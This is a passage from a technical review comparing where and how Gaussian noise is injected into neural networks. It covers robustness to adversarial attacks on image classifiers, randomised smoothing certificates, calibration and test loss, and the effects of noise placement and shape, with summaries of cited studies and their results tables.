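The network with noise on both the image and the later layers was the most robust. In the run with 0.3 on the image, more than doubling the variance there did not make up for removing the noise from the later layers. That run makes this a better comparison than Camuto and colleagues' plots, which held σ² fixed. But the test tried only one larger setting, and it did not match the settings for accuracy on clean images. VGG-16 has 13 convolutional layers, so the all-layer version also still added noise at 12 more points.

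Adding noise at more points may also make the attacker's gradients more random. To check for this, Dziedzic and Krishnan attacked Random Self-Ensemble with PGD, averaging each gradient over ten draws of the noise. This cut accuracy by about 10% compared with ordinary PGD, and using more draws had little further effect. They concluded that Random Self-Ensemble obscures its gradients to some extent, but averaging was not enough to defeat it. The placement test used C&W, so it does not show whether all-layer noise would still do better under PGD with averaged gradients.

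Attacks that use no gradients don't settle the matter either. Athalye and colleagues treat it as a warning sign when such an attack beats a gradient-based one, since that suggests the gradients are poor. Dziedzic and Krishnan found that the Boundary attack, which walks at random along the border between two classes, failed against Random Self-Ensemble. But the noise moves that border on every run, and only about 20% of the misclassified images the attack started from were still misclassified when the network ran again. Because the noise disrupts the attack, the attack's failure doesn't show that the gradients are sound.

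Adding noise to the inputs of a network trained without noise is a much weaker defence. When the attacker did not know about the defence, the noise restored accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 0% to about 85%, and compressing the image worked about as well. These attacks were designed to find the smallest change that would cause an error, so a slight disturbance often undid them. An attacker who prepared for strong noise and had an unlimited number of steps brought the accuracy back to 0%.

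### When the network learns its own noise level

In *Parametric Noise Injection*, Rakin, He and Fan (2018) scaled the noise in each layer to the standard deviation of the values it was added to, then multiplied it by a coefficient α learned during training. α started at 0.25, which gives the noise a quarter of the standard deviation of those values.

With ordinary training, every noise coefficient α in a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 fell below 0.01, because noise raises the training loss and so training removes it. The network classified 92.1% of clean images correctly but 0% under a PGD attack that could change each pixel value by up to 8/255. With adversarial training, accuracy under PGD was 45.9%. Some of the early layers kept substantial noise, with one α as high as 0.77, but many later layers still had an α close to zero.

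Those results are for noise on the weights. Rakin and colleagues also tried noise on the image and on the activations, always with adversarial training. They tested each network with its noise on and then with it off:

| Where the noise goes | Accuracy under PGD, noise on | Accuracy under PGD, noise off |
|---|---|---|
| Image only | 43.3% | 34.9% |
| Inputs of every layer, including the image | 43.6% | 33.5% |
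| Outputs of every layer | 43.8% | 33.9% |
| Weights | 45.9% | 31.5% |

Adversarial training without noise scored 39.1%. With noise on at test time, adding it to every layer had almost no advantage over adding it to the image, as the scores differed by about half a percentage point. With the noise off, all four networks did worse than the one trained without noise. The gain therefore came from the noise at test time, and the weights had become less robust. Rakin and colleagues repeated the test for weight noise on networks of seven sizes. With the noise off, only the deepest, ResNet-56, beat plain adversarial training, by 41.6% to 40.1%.

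They argued that the gain with noise on was real, because their method showed none of the five warning signs of hidden gradients that Athalye and colleagues had listed. Accuracy also stopped falling after about 40 PGD steps. But Athalye and colleagues had cautioned that their list might not catch every case, and taking more steps is not a substitute for averaging the gradient over the noise at each step.

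Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, added the missing test. They trained ResNet-50 networks on 100 classes of ImageNet, with adversarial training throughout, and averaged the attacker's gradients over 25 draws of the noise. At a limit of 4/255, the results under PGD were:

| Network | Ordinary PGD | PGD with averaged gradients |
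|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training only | 50.9% | (no noise to average) |
| With learned noise on layer outputs | 55.1% | 42.6% |
| With learned noise on weights | 60.6% | 44.5% |

Both kinds of noise seemed to help until the attacker averaged over them, and then both were worse than no noise. The same reversal appeared at a limit of 2/255 and in DeiT-S, a transformer trained on all 1,000 classes, though there the losses were only one or two percentage points. (Against the weaker FGSM attack, the noisy transformers kept a small advantage even with averaging.)

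One possible reason is that the noise makes gradients misleading during training, which may produce weaker adversarial examples that teach the network less. This would also explain why the noisy ResNet-50s were more accurate on clean images (about 82% compared with 78%) and why Rakin and colleagues' networks did worse with their noise turned off. Popovic and colleagues did not test this explanation.

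### Attackers who can only send queries

Some attackers cannot see the weights and can only submit images and read the scores. They try a small change to the image and keep it if it moves the score in the direction they want. Test-time noise interferes with this comparison because it changes the score even when the image stays the same.

Nguyen, Lao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*, compared noise on the image with noise on hidden layers as defenses against query-based attacks. They added small amounts of noise to networks that had already been trained. They chose the noise levels so that both placements reduced accuracy on clean images by about the same amount, which makes the comparison fairer than using equal σ².

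Hidden noise protected better than input noise in most cases against attacks that use the model's output scores. For a VGG19 on CIFAR-10, where either placement reduced clean accuracy to about 95%, accuracy after 10,000 queries of the Square attack was 58.4% with hidden noise and 27.1% with input noise. For a ResNet50 the figures were closer, at 52.8% and 48.8%, and at a higher noise level input noise did slightly better. Input noise also did better against SignFlip, which uses only the predicted class, leaving the VGG19 with 86.0% accuracy compared with 76.5% for hidden noise.

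Nguyen and colleagues explain the advantage of hidden noise by comparing how much the noise changes the score with how much the attacker's trial change does. The attacker is more likely to choose wrongly when the noise's effect is large relative to that of the trial change. They found that, for the same loss of clean accuracy, noise in deeper layers could change the scores of correctly classified images more than input noise could.

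Averaging over repeated queries weakens this defence too. When the Square attack used its 10,000 queries in groups of ten repeats, the VGG19's accuracy fell to 23.1% with hidden noise and 3.2% with input noise. Hidden noise still protected better than input noise, but both accuracies were far lower than without averaging.

### A guarantee from noise on the input

Randomised smoothing turns the noise into part of the classifier's definition. It adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of an input, classifies each copy with an ordinary "base" network, and returns the class that wins most often. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how large a change this vote can withstand. If the top class wins with probability at least p_A, and every other class with probability at most p_B, the prediction stays the same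 for any change shorter than

R = ½σ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the Gaussian probability Φ from the previous section. For example, if σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.8 and p_B = 0.1, then Φ⁻¹(p_A) is 0.84 and Φ⁻¹(p_B) is −1.28. The certified radius R is 0.25 × 2.12, or about 0.53.

The proof is easiest to follow with two classes. An attacker who changes the input by δ moves the centre of the Gaussian cloud of noisy copies by δ. We know only that the base network gives class A to a fraction p_A of the original cloud. Among all base networks for which this is true, the one that loses the most votes for A after the move has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. Even for that network, A keeps a share of

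Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ)

If the base network assigns an input to class A with probability p_A > 1/2 under Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the majority vote over noisy copies of the input stays the same for any perturbation δ with ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A). This radius equals the distance the previous section calculated for a linear classifier from its error rate in noise. For a curved boundary, the guarantee applies only to the vote, not to the base network. Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius can be guaranteed without further knowledge of the base network.

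The theorem covers any base network, but a network trained without noisy images will often misclassify them, which makes p_A small. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained with the same input noise that they used in the vote. This training raises p_A, but the network still has no certified radius without the vote, because the guarantee comes from the test-time noise.

On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 with σ = 0.25 classified 67% of images correctly, and 49% both correctly and with a certified radius of at least 0.5. Certifying larger radii required more noise, which reduced accuracy. At σ = 1, 44% of images were classified correctly, and 12% both correctly and with a certified radius of at least 3. Each certificate had up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, because the probabilities have to be estimated from samples. Certifying an image took 100,000 noisy copies and 110 seconds, while a prediction without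 a certificate took 100 copies and 0.15 seconds.

The input is the simplest place for this noise because a change of length ‖δ‖ moves the cloud by exactly ‖δ‖. At a hidden layer, the earlier layers may have stretched the change. In the tiny network, W_1 can stretch a change by a factor of up to 2.3, so for the same σ and probabilities, the certified radius is 2.3 times smaller with noise on the hidden layer.

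*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (2018), which gave an earlier and looser guarantee, allows noise on the input or at a later layer but recommends placing it early. Adding noise deeper in the network requires multiplying the bounds for all the earlier layers, which makes the result less and less precise. Training can also enlarge the activations before the noise, as in the section on rescaling, which would invalidate the guarantee. The method prevents this by setting a fixed limit on how much those layers can amplify a change to the input, which isn't necessary when the noise is added to the image itself.

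Cohen and colleagues' guarantee can still apply to all-layer noise, because their theorem allows the base network to be random. The hidden-layer noise counts as part of the base network, and σ in the formula is the standard deviation of the input noise alone. Random Self-Ensemble adds noise with σ = 0.2 to the image. If it used a majority vote instead of averaging probabilities, an image with p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1 would have a certified radius of 0.26. The hidden-layer noise would increase this radius only if it made the base network's votes more consistent, and fresh noise at test time usually makes them less consistent.

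### Compared with adversarial training

In recent tests, adding noise only during training did little to protect against strong attacks. *PRBench* (2025) compares training methods under AutoAttack, which *VanillaBench* (2026) describes as a widely accepted combination of four attacks. An image classifier trained with Gaussian noise on its inputs had 84.0% accuracy on clean images and 0.0% under AutoAttack, the same as a classifier trained without noise. A classifier adversarially trained with PGD had 35.1% accuracy under AutoAttack, but only 68.3% on clean images.

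The noise did help against random changes. On a score for how well predictions withstand uniform noise of up to 0.1 per pixel value, the classifier trained with Gaussian noise reached 70.1%, compared with 3.7% for ordinary training. Adversarial training scored 93.6%, so it was better even at the task that noise training resembles more closely. (The score can exceed clean accuracy, so it does not penalise adversarial training for its extra mistakes on clean images.)

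This is consistent with the protection that Liu and colleagues found for train-only noise, because their test used smaller changes. The C&W attack fooled their undefended VGG-16 more than 99% of the time with changes of average length 0.21. A limit of 8/255 per pixel value allows a total length of up to 1.74 across the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. The modest increase in margin from noise training can matter at a length of 0.21 and make no difference at 1.74.

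The best adversarially trained networks now score well above the 47% that Athalye and colleagues measured in 2018. *Auto-ART* (2026) lists several from a March 2026 snapshot of RobustBench, a public leaderboard, with 63% to 66% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255 and 87% to 94% clean accuracy. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) puts a larger network first on the same leaderboard. The certificates from randomised smoothing are hard to compare with these figures because they limit the total length of the change instead of the change to each pixel value, and they hold against every possible attack within that limit.

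It is less clear whether test-time noise adds anything to adversarial training. Dziedzic and Krishnan combined adversarial training with noise on every layer of a ResNet-20, and the combination beat either method alone on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, under both PGD and C&W with averaging. Popovic and colleagues found the opposite for learned noise in larger networks. The noise levels may explain some of the disagreement. Dziedzic and Krishnan set theirs by hand, and report that learning them usually made the noise too small and the network much less robust. The number of noise draws could also matter. In August 2026, *Faults That Fortify* still listed attacks that average over the noise as a known limit of random defences.

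The closest recent comparison of where to add noise is *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, which used small networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. Input noise with a standard deviation of 0.45 protected against weak and moderate attacks about as well as hidden-layer noise shaped to match the effects of an attack. The shaped hidden noise was better against strong attacks, and combining it with input noise of standard deviation 0.25 worked better than either alone. Adversarial training still did best, keeping 74% accuracy under PGD with a limit of 0.1, compared with 57% for the shaped hidden noise. The paper does not mention averaging the attack's gradients over the noise, so the true gap may be wider.

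## Which gives lower test loss and better calibration?

Neither placement has a consistent advantage in test loss or calibration. In the closest comparison, Ferianc and colleagues tuned Gaussian noise on the inputs and on the hidden layers separately. The differences were mostly small, and the better placement varied between data sets. Small networks seem to generalise better and have better calibration with noise on every layer than with no noise, but a penalty on the network's slopes can provide at least part of this benefit without any noise.

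### Test loss with noise on every layer

Camuto and colleagues compared training without noise, training with noise of variance 0.1 on every layer, and training with the explicit regulariser R in place of the noise. They tracked the test loss of small convolutional networks on SVHN and of four-layer fully connected networks on SVHN and Boston house prices. The curves for noise and for R were almost the same, and both were clearly separate from the curve for training without noise. Camuto and colleagues concluded that R accounts for most of the noise's regularising effect.

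None of these comparisons includes a network with noise on the inputs alone. All-layer noise contains input noise, so the input noise could account for some or all of the difference. The results are also shown only as curves, without a table of final losses, so the size of the effect is hard to state.

Camuto and colleagues went further and argued that noise and R take a network along almost identical paths through weight space. Their evidence was that, in networks with two layers of 32 units, the trace of the loss's Hessian with respect to the weights changed in nearly the same way under noise and under R. The trace measures how sharply the loss curves around the current weights, but it is a single number, so networks with very different weights can have the same trace.

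The trace was lower with noise than without on SVHN and Boston house prices, but not on CIFAR-10. Networks with a flatter loss often generalise better, though Camuto and colleagues acknowledge that this link is contentious. For instance, the rescaling described earlier can change a ReLU network's trace without changing the function it computes.

### What calibration measures

A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. Of all the images to which it gives a top probability of 0.8, it should classify 80% correctly. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts the test predictions into bins by confidence, finds the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps:

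ECE = Σ_b (n_b/n) |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and n is the total. Suppose a classifier makes 60 predictions with confidence 0.9 and gets 48 right, and 40 with confidence 0.6 and gets 26 right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.10 and 0.05, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08, or 8%.

A model can have a low ECE and still predict poorly. Camuto and colleagues point out that random guessing can give an ECE near zero when every class is equally common.

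For a classifier, test loss depends on both accuracy and calibration. The network that Ferianc and colleagues trained on SVHN without noise misclassified 16.3% of the test images and had a test loss of 1.43. If it had made the same predictions with 83.7% confidence each time, and divided the remaining probability equally among the other nine classes, its loss would have been about 0.80. Much of its test loss therefore came from poor probability estimates, so noise can greatly lower the loss of such a network without correcting any predictions.

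### Calibration with noise on every layer

Camuto and colleagues measured calibration on SVHN and CIFAR-10, using fully connected and convolutional networks. Networks trained with noise on every layer had a lower ECE than those trained without noise, and R provided some of the same improvement. Networks trained with noise or R spread the probability more widely across classes, while those trained without either often put nearly all of it on one class. This comparison has no input-only run either.

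The proposed theoretical explanation is that noise shrinks the network's Jacobians, that small Jacobians indicate a less complex network, and that less complex networks tend to be better calibrated. Other researchers have observed this link between complexity and calibration in experiments, but it is unproven.

A simpler explanation is that noise limits the size of the logits. In the example from the section on margins, there is one training point at x = 1 and one of the other class at x = −1. Without noise, the training loss keeps falling as the gap between the logits grows, so the classifier's confidence approaches 100%. With input noise of variance σ², the gap that minimises the expected training loss is 2x/σ². This gap gives the exact probability that a noisy input at x came from each class, so the classifier is perfectly calibrated on noisy inputs.

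On clean inputs, however, the same classifier is underconfident. At σ² = 1, it classifies both points correctly, but its confidence at x = 1 is 0.88, so its ECE on the two points is 12%.

Noise on a hidden layer lowers confidence further. Suppose the network has one hidden unit, which copies x and then receives its own noise of variance 1. The total variance is 2, and the best classifier's confidence at x = 1 is 0.73. If training enlarges the hidden activation, the confidence rises back towards 0.88. At equal σ², all-layer noise can improve calibration more than input noise when networks are very overconfident, but make it worse when input noise has already corrected the overconfidence. Either result could come from the total amount of noise rather than its placement.

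Temperature scaling can also lower a network's confidence after training. It divides every logit by the same constant, chosen on held-out data, and leaves every predicted class unchanged. A useful test of noise placement would be to compare the networks' test losses after applying temperature scaling to all of them.

### The randomness that R leaves out

R describes the average effect of the noise on the loss. Each training step uses particular random draws of the noise, so its gradient differs from the average gradient. This difference is the implicit effect, which Camuto, Wang and colleagues studied in 2021. It averages to zero, so it adds no penalty to the loss, but it can still change the weights that training reaches.

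Gaussian noise in the activations makes the gradient noise non-Gaussian. The gradient for a weight is the activation that enters it multiplied by an error signal passed back from the output. Both contain noise, and the product of two noisy values is extreme more often than a single noisy value. For example, the product of two independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance 1 also has variance 1, but it is more than 4 away from zero about 100 times as often as either number alone.

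Camuto, Wang and colleagues prove bounds on how heavy these tails can be. For activation functions like the ReLU, the probability that the gradient noise exceeds a size x is at most

2 exp(−(x/C)^(1/r))

where C is a constant and a larger r allows heavier tails. Gaussian noise has r = ½. Additive noise in the network gives r = 1 for the gradients at every layer. Multiplicative noise gives r = (L + i)/2 for the weights of layer i in a network with L layers, so in a four-layer network r rises from 2.5 at the first layer to 4 at the last.

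These are upper bounds, and the proof shows they are tight only for networks with one input and one unit per layer. Measurements at the start of training agreed with the general pattern. In a four-layer network with 256 units per layer, the gradient noise had heavy tails even after averaging over the whole data set. With multiplicative noise, the tails were lighter nearer the input, as the bounds suggest. The gradient noise was also skewed. When Camuto, Wang and colleagues removed the nonlinear activation functions, the skew disappeared but the heavy tails remained.

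To study the effect on training, they modelled the gradient noise with α-stable distributions, which include the Gaussian at α = 2 and have heavier tails as α falls. In a simulation with a single weight, heavy-tailed noise shifted the weight's most frequent values away from the minima of the loss. At α = 1.1, adding skew made this shift much larger.

The α-stable model is more extreme than the gradient theorem of Camuto, Wang and colleagues implies, because an α-stable distribution with α below 2 has infinite variance, while the bounds above guarantee a finite one. The case for the model therefore rests on how well it fits measured gradients. They also prove an upper bound on the bias that such noise can cause, but an upper bound doesn't show that the bias is large.

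### Averaging over more noise

A more direct test of the implicit effect is to average the loss over several noise draws before each training step. One draw gives ordinary training with noise. More draws reduce the randomness, until only the average penalty is left. Camuto, Wang and colleagues tried this on a sum of sine waves with additive noise and on MNIST with multiplicative noise. On both, the training loss improved gradually with more draws.

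They then used the sine-wave data to test whether the shape of the gradient noise mattered. They fitted an α-stable and a Gaussian distribution to the gradient noise of one-draw training, then added random numbers from one or the other to the gradients of 16-draw training. Networks given the α-stable numbers followed the same training path as with one draw, while those given the Gaussian numbers did better, which suggests that the heavy tails and skew cause much of the harm.

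Because a lower training loss need not mean a lower test loss, Camuto, Wang and colleagues also measured test loss on SVHN, using networks with two layers of 256 units and multiplicative noise. As they raised the noise variance, the gradient noise became more heavy-tailed and skewed, and training with more noise draws began to give a lower test loss than training with fewer.

On SVHN and CIFAR-10, convolutional networks trained with R consistently had a lower test loss than those trained with additive noise of variance 0.1. The paper does not make the same claim for fully connected networks.

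This result qualifies the 2020 finding that noise and R have almost the same effect on training. Both papers used SVHN, the same convolutional design and the same noise variance, but the learning rate was 0.001 in 2020 and 0.0003 in 2021. Both findings can be true if the difference between noise and R is consistent but small compared with how much both differ from training without noise.

The advantage of R may not come entirely from removing the randomness. The simplified R for classifiers only approximates the average penalty, so training with it minimises a different average loss from training with noise. Averaging over noise draws is a cleaner test of the effect of randomness because it keeps the average loss the same. With averaging, the benefit on test data emerged as the noise grew stronger.

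Neither experiment compared noise placements. Input noise reaches both the activations and the error signal, so it should also produce some heavy-tailed gradient noise. All-layer noise adds more sources of randomness and probably produces more of this gradient noise at equal σ², which would be a disadvantage if the randomness is harmful. But it may not always be harmful. Wei and colleagues, who had earlier separated the two effects for dropout, described the randomness as a second form of regularisation.

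### Penalising slopes without noise

If the randomness does more harm than good, one can penalise the Jacobians directly instead. For input noise, Rifai and colleagues had already found that an explicit penalty on J_0 gave almost the same test errors as the noise. The equivalent penalty for all-layer noise is R, but it requires the derivatives of every output with respect to every layer's activations, which take a lot of computation in a large network.

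*DREG* tests a cheaper penalty that treats each layer separately. It is

(1/L) Σ_k Σ_i φ′(z_(k,i))² ‖W_(k,i)‖²

where z_(k,i) is the value that unit i of layer k receives before its activation function φ, φ′ is the slope of φ, and W_(k,i) is the unit's row of weights. The sum over i is the squared Frobenius norm of D_k, the layer's own Jacobian. Multiplied by σ², it gives the disturbance that small noise on a layer's inputs causes at that layer's outputs. R instead follows the noise all the way to the network's outputs. In the three-weight chain, where every φ′ is 1, the DREG penalty is ordinary weight decay.

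The experiments covered four activation functions, six regularisers, eight data sets and five random seeds, for 960 runs in total. All the networks were fully connected, with two or three hidden layers. DREG used the same penalty strength throughout. The average test accuracies were close together:

| Regulariser | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|
| DREG | 76.70% |
| Dropout | 76.55% |
| Spectral normalisation | 76.43% |
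| Weight decay | 76.37% |
| Input-gradient penalty | 76.36% |
| None | 76.27% |

Across the 32 combinations of activation function and data set, DREG had a statistically significant advantage over no regulariser, weight decay and the input-gradient penalty. Its advantage was not significant over dropout or over spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer's weights can stretch the values they receive.

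DREG's largest gain was on MNIST with 3,500 training images and 40% of the labels corrupted, where it beat the average of the other methods by 1.29 percentage points. The paper attributes such gains to small training sets. But on Yelp reviews, with 5,600 training examples, DREG was 0.02 points worse than that average.

DREG's lead over the input-gradient penalty is weak evidence for regularising every layer. The input-gradient penalty is the closest method in this test to noise on the inputs alone, but it penalises the slope of the loss, not the slopes of the outputs. With squared error and one output, the slope of the loss is the output's slope multiplied by the prediction error. The input-gradient penalty therefore vanishes on any example the network fits exactly, while the penalty from input noise remains. The experiments also included no networks trained with Gaussian noise, and they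 compared accuracy, not calibration.

### Noise on the inputs or on the hidden layers

Ferianc and colleagues compared Gaussian noise on the inputs with Gaussian noise on the hidden layers, along with many other kinds of training noise. They added the hidden-layer noise at every layer except the last and left the input clean, so the comparison doesn't include a network with noise on every layer.

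They first tuned the learning rate and weight decay without noise. They kept those settings and allowed 50 trials to tune each kind of noise, then took the setting with the lowest validation loss for each kind and trained it three times. Tuning each kind separately is fairer than using equal σ², because each placement gets a strength that suits it.

The table gives the average results on four image data sets. CIFAR-100 contains photographs from 100 classes, and TinyImageNet from 200. The SVHN network was fully connected, and the others were ResNets. The table also includes dropout for comparison, since it too acts on the hidden layers.

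| Data set | Measure | No noise | Input noise | Hidden noise | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Error | 16.33% | 16.45% | 16.33% | 13.83% |
| | ECE | 13.10% | 13.24% | 13.09% | 5.33% |
| | Test loss | 1.43 | 1.43 | 1.41 | 0.51 |
| CIFAR-10 | Error | 12.04% | 12.02% | 11.44% | 8.93% |
| | ECE | 4.02% | 4.22% | 5.50% | 4.48% |
| | Test loss | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| CIFAR-100 | Error | 44.69% | 44.34% | 44.58% | 41.51% |
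| | ECE | 5.76% | 5.42% | 5.12% | 5.48% |
| | Test loss | 1.85 | 1.84 | 1.84 | 1.71 |
| TinyImageNet | Error | 54.15% | 53.28% | 53.96% | 43.26% |
| | ECE | 16.43% | 15.96% | 14.77% | 10.31% |
| | Test loss | 2.80 | 2.75 | 2.74 | 1.97 |

The test losses for input and hidden noise never differ by more than 0.02. The clearest difference between the placements is on CIFAR-10, where hidden noise gave a lower error but noticeably worse calibration. On TinyImageNet, input noise gave the lower error and hidden noise gave the lower ECE, although the ECE with input noise varied between runs by more than the gap between the two placements.

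Both kinds of Gaussian noise were weak. The search capped the standard deviation at 0.1, so the variance was at most 0.01, a tenth of what Camuto and colleagues used. Dropout could disturb the network much more, and it had lower error and test loss on all four data sets. The small effect of Gaussian noise here is therefore not evidence that hidden-layer noise in general has little benefit. Rescaling may also have counteracted additive noise more easily than dropout.

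Image changes that resemble natural variation worked better than Gaussian noise. Random cropping and flipping cut the CIFAR-10 error to 5.39% and the expected calibration error to 1.92%. The strength of Gaussian input noise tuned on one image data set also transferred poorly to others.

Gaussian noise did better on regression with tabular data. Ferianc and colleagues ranked the methods on five such data sets, using both squared error and a loss that also measures the quality of the network's uncertainty estimates. Gaussian noise on the weights and on the hidden layers ranked in the top two, and Gaussian noise on the inputs came third.

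On altered test data, input noise was among the three best methods and hidden noise was not. Some of the alterations added Gaussian noise to the inputs or multiplied the inputs by it, which closely resembles training with input noise.

They also combined the three best methods for each task. For tabular regression, these were noise on the weights, the hidden layers and the inputs, so the combination included all-layer noise. On ordinary test data, regression often did better with a single kind of noise than with a combination. This is weak evidence against all-layer noise, because the combination also included weight noise.

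### When noise lowers clean accuracy

Too much noise makes a network worse on clean data. *Convergence Analysis of Two-Layer Neural Networks under Gaussian Input Masking* shows this for multiplicative noise of standard deviation κ on the inputs alone. On CIFAR-10, a network with one hidden layer of 4,096 units became slightly more accurate at κ ≈ 0.2, but its accuracy then fell steadily as κ increased, to 49.9% at κ = 1.8. The gain at low noise occurred even though training already included dropout, label smoothing, and random cropping and flipping.

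A network with four convolutional layers did not benefit from the noise. Its accuracy stayed at about 71% at κ = 0.2 and fell at higher values. The network already had three dropout layers and batch normalisation, so it may have needed less further regularisation.

The paper also proves that, for a sufficiently wide two-layer network and small enough noise, the clean training loss falls quickly to a floor that depends on κ. In a test on 500 artificial examples, the loss levelled off at a higher value as κ increased. The floor exists because training with noise does not minimise the clean loss. A little noise can reduce overfitting, but too much prevents the network from learning the pattern in the data.

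The training method can also make noise more harmful. In one experiment, five machines each trained a copy of a network on noisy MNIST images and periodically averaged their weights. Strong noise reduced accuracy much more when each machine took 20 or 40 steps between averages than when it took one. The paper suggests that the extra steps gave each copy more time to fit the noise.

Some users may accept lower accuracy in return for privacy. In a membership inference attack, an attacker uses a network's output probabilities to guess whether an example was in its training set. This often works because networks are more confident on examples they have trained on. The paper measured the success of these attacks by AUC, where 0.5 means random guessing and 1 means perfect detection. After 120 epochs of training on CIFAR-10, the AUC was 0.782 without noise, 0.692 at κ = 0.5 and 0.543 at κ = 1.8.

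## Does it matter which hidden layers get the noise, and what shape it has?

Both the choice of layer and the shape of the noise matter for robustness. In two studies of image classifiers, perturbing an early hidden layer during training generally protected a network better than perturbing a late one. Noise shaped like the changes a network will face also worked better than independent noise of the same total variance. There is less evidence about accuracy on clean data, and very little about transformers, the type of network used in today's language models.

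### How much noise each layer tolerates

In *Walking Noise*, Borras, Klein and Fröning (2022) added Gaussian noise to a single layer, choosing a different layer in each experiment. They left the noise on after training to imitate analogue chips, whose calculations are noisy.

They measured tolerance by the midpoint noise level μ, the standard deviation at which accuracy has fallen halfway from its best value to random guessing. For a ten-class network with a best accuracy of 70%, this is the noise level at which accuracy is 40%. To find it, they trained networks at many noise levels σ and fitted an S-shaped curve:

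accuracy(σ) = a_min + 2δ / (1 + e^((σ − μ)/s))

Here a_min is the accuracy of guessing, δ is half the gap between guessing and the best accuracy, and s sets how gradual the fall is.

The data sets were MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and a collection of spoken commands. The networks, all small, were a fully connected one with layers of 64 units, the convolutional LeNet-5, and another convolutional one for speech. Training with noise made a large difference to all of them. For LeNet-5 on CIFAR-10, with noise on every layer and no batch normalisation, μ was 0.25 when the noise was added only after training and 1.62 when it was also added during training.

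When noise was added to only one layer, the middle layers tolerated the most noise and the first and last layers the least. This was clearest for layers with weights in networks with batch normalisation. Without batch normalisation, the last two layers of LeNet-5 were exceptionally tolerant. Borras and colleagues suggest this is because these layers have few values for the noise to disturb and the many weights before them can produce large activations.

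A layer with a high midpoint noise level isn't necessarily a good place for regularising noise. Noise there may change little, in which case the network would learn little from training with it. The noise also stayed on after training in all the experiments, so they don't show which placement gives the best accuracy without noise.

### How training drowns the noise out

Borras and colleagues observed weights growing to drown out additive noise, as the rescaling argument predicts. In LeNet-5 with batch normalisation, the average weight in the noisy layer was 13 to 51 times as large as when they restricted the weights to between −1 and 1. Without batch normalisation, the ratio was between 0.6 and 1.7, so the weights did not grow consistently.

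The order of the operations explains the difference. The noise came straight after the layer's weights and before the normalisation. If the weights grow tenfold, the signal grows tenfold and the noise stays the same. Once the signal is much larger than the noise, normalisation divides both by about ten, so the next layer receives the same signal with a tenth of the noise. Without normalisation, the later weights would have to shrink to compensate. When the noise came after the normalisation, larger weights no longer helped, and tolerance levelled off. Batch normalisation can therefore block rescaling or make it easier, depending on whether the noise comes before or after it.

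In *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks*, Klein (2025) interprets the same experiments differently, claiming that batch normalisation suppresses weight growth and often lowers tolerance. The weight measurements from 2022 contradict the first claim, but the second holds for some networks. With additive noise on every layer, batch normalisation lowered the tolerance of the fully connected network on all five data sets, but raised that of LeNet-5 on all four image sets.

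Larger weights do not make multiplicative noise relatively smaller, but the networks became robust to it in another way. With batch normalisation, some layers could receive multiplicative noise with a standard deviation of 10 billion while accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by no more than 10 percentage points. The activations in these layers had split into two groups, one near zero and one very large. Multiplying zero by a random number still gives zero, so later layers could distinguish the two groups even though the exact values were meaningless. When Borras and colleagues replaced all the values in each group with a single number, accuracy barely changed.

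This on–off code failed when the noise was in the last layers, which have to decode it. With multiplicative noise on every layer, no network had a midpoint noise level above 1.

Klein also reports that, among larger networks with additive noise on every layer, training with noise raised the midpoint noise level of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from 0.49 to 3.02. But each network was most accurate at the noise level it had trained with, and accuracy fell quickly at lower or higher levels. Drawing a new noise level at random for each training input made networks robust over a wider range. Turning the noise off after training also changes the noise level, so using strong noise only during training may reduce clean accuracy for the same reason.

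### Worst-case perturbations at different depths

*Training Robust Deep Neural Networks via Adversarial Noise Propagation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2019) perturbs hidden layers with worst-case changes instead of Gaussian noise. Each training step already computes how the loss changes with every activation. The method stores these gradients and, on the next pass, moves each layer's values a small distance in the direction that raises the loss. A Gaussian perturbation of the same length does much less harm, as is also true at the input.

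In one study, VGG-16 networks were trained on CIFAR-10 with one layer perturbed at a time. The deeper the perturbed layer, the less robust the network was to both FGSM attacks and corruptions such as blur. When the first few layers were perturbed together, robustness was highest with the first four, and perturbing more did not improve it.

They argue that an early perturbation can change the output more because it passes through more weight matrices, and they support this with an upper bound that multiplies each layer's perturbation by all the later weights. But later weights increase the product only if they amplify the perturbation. In the three-weight chain with every weight at ½, a perturbation of the input shrinks to an eighth of its size by the output, while one added just before the last weight shrinks only to half. The experiments are therefore better evidence for favouring early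 layers than the bound is.

The layer experiments measured adversarial robustness only with FGSM, a weak attack. Under PGD, a VGG-16 trained with the method kept 28.9% accuracy, compared with 41.4% for adversarial training with PGD, though the method was more accurate on clean images (91.7% compared with 83.1%).

A network trained with Gaussian noise on its inputs scored 117.2 for errors on corrupted images, on a scale where an ordinary network scores 100 and lower is better. With the worst-case perturbations instead, the score was 75.7.

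### Noise shaped by the changes a network will face

*Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* compares three shapes of Gaussian noise in a single hidden layer. Identity covariance gives every unit independent noise of the same variance. Diagonal covariance keeps the noise independent but varies its variance from unit to unit. Full covariance also correlates the noise between units.

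The shape comes from pairs of images, one clean and one altered, for example by blurring. It is based on the covariance of the differences between the layer's activations for the two images in each pair, so the noise is largest in the directions in which the alteration moves the activations. A scaling factor keeps the average variance per unit the same for all three shapes.

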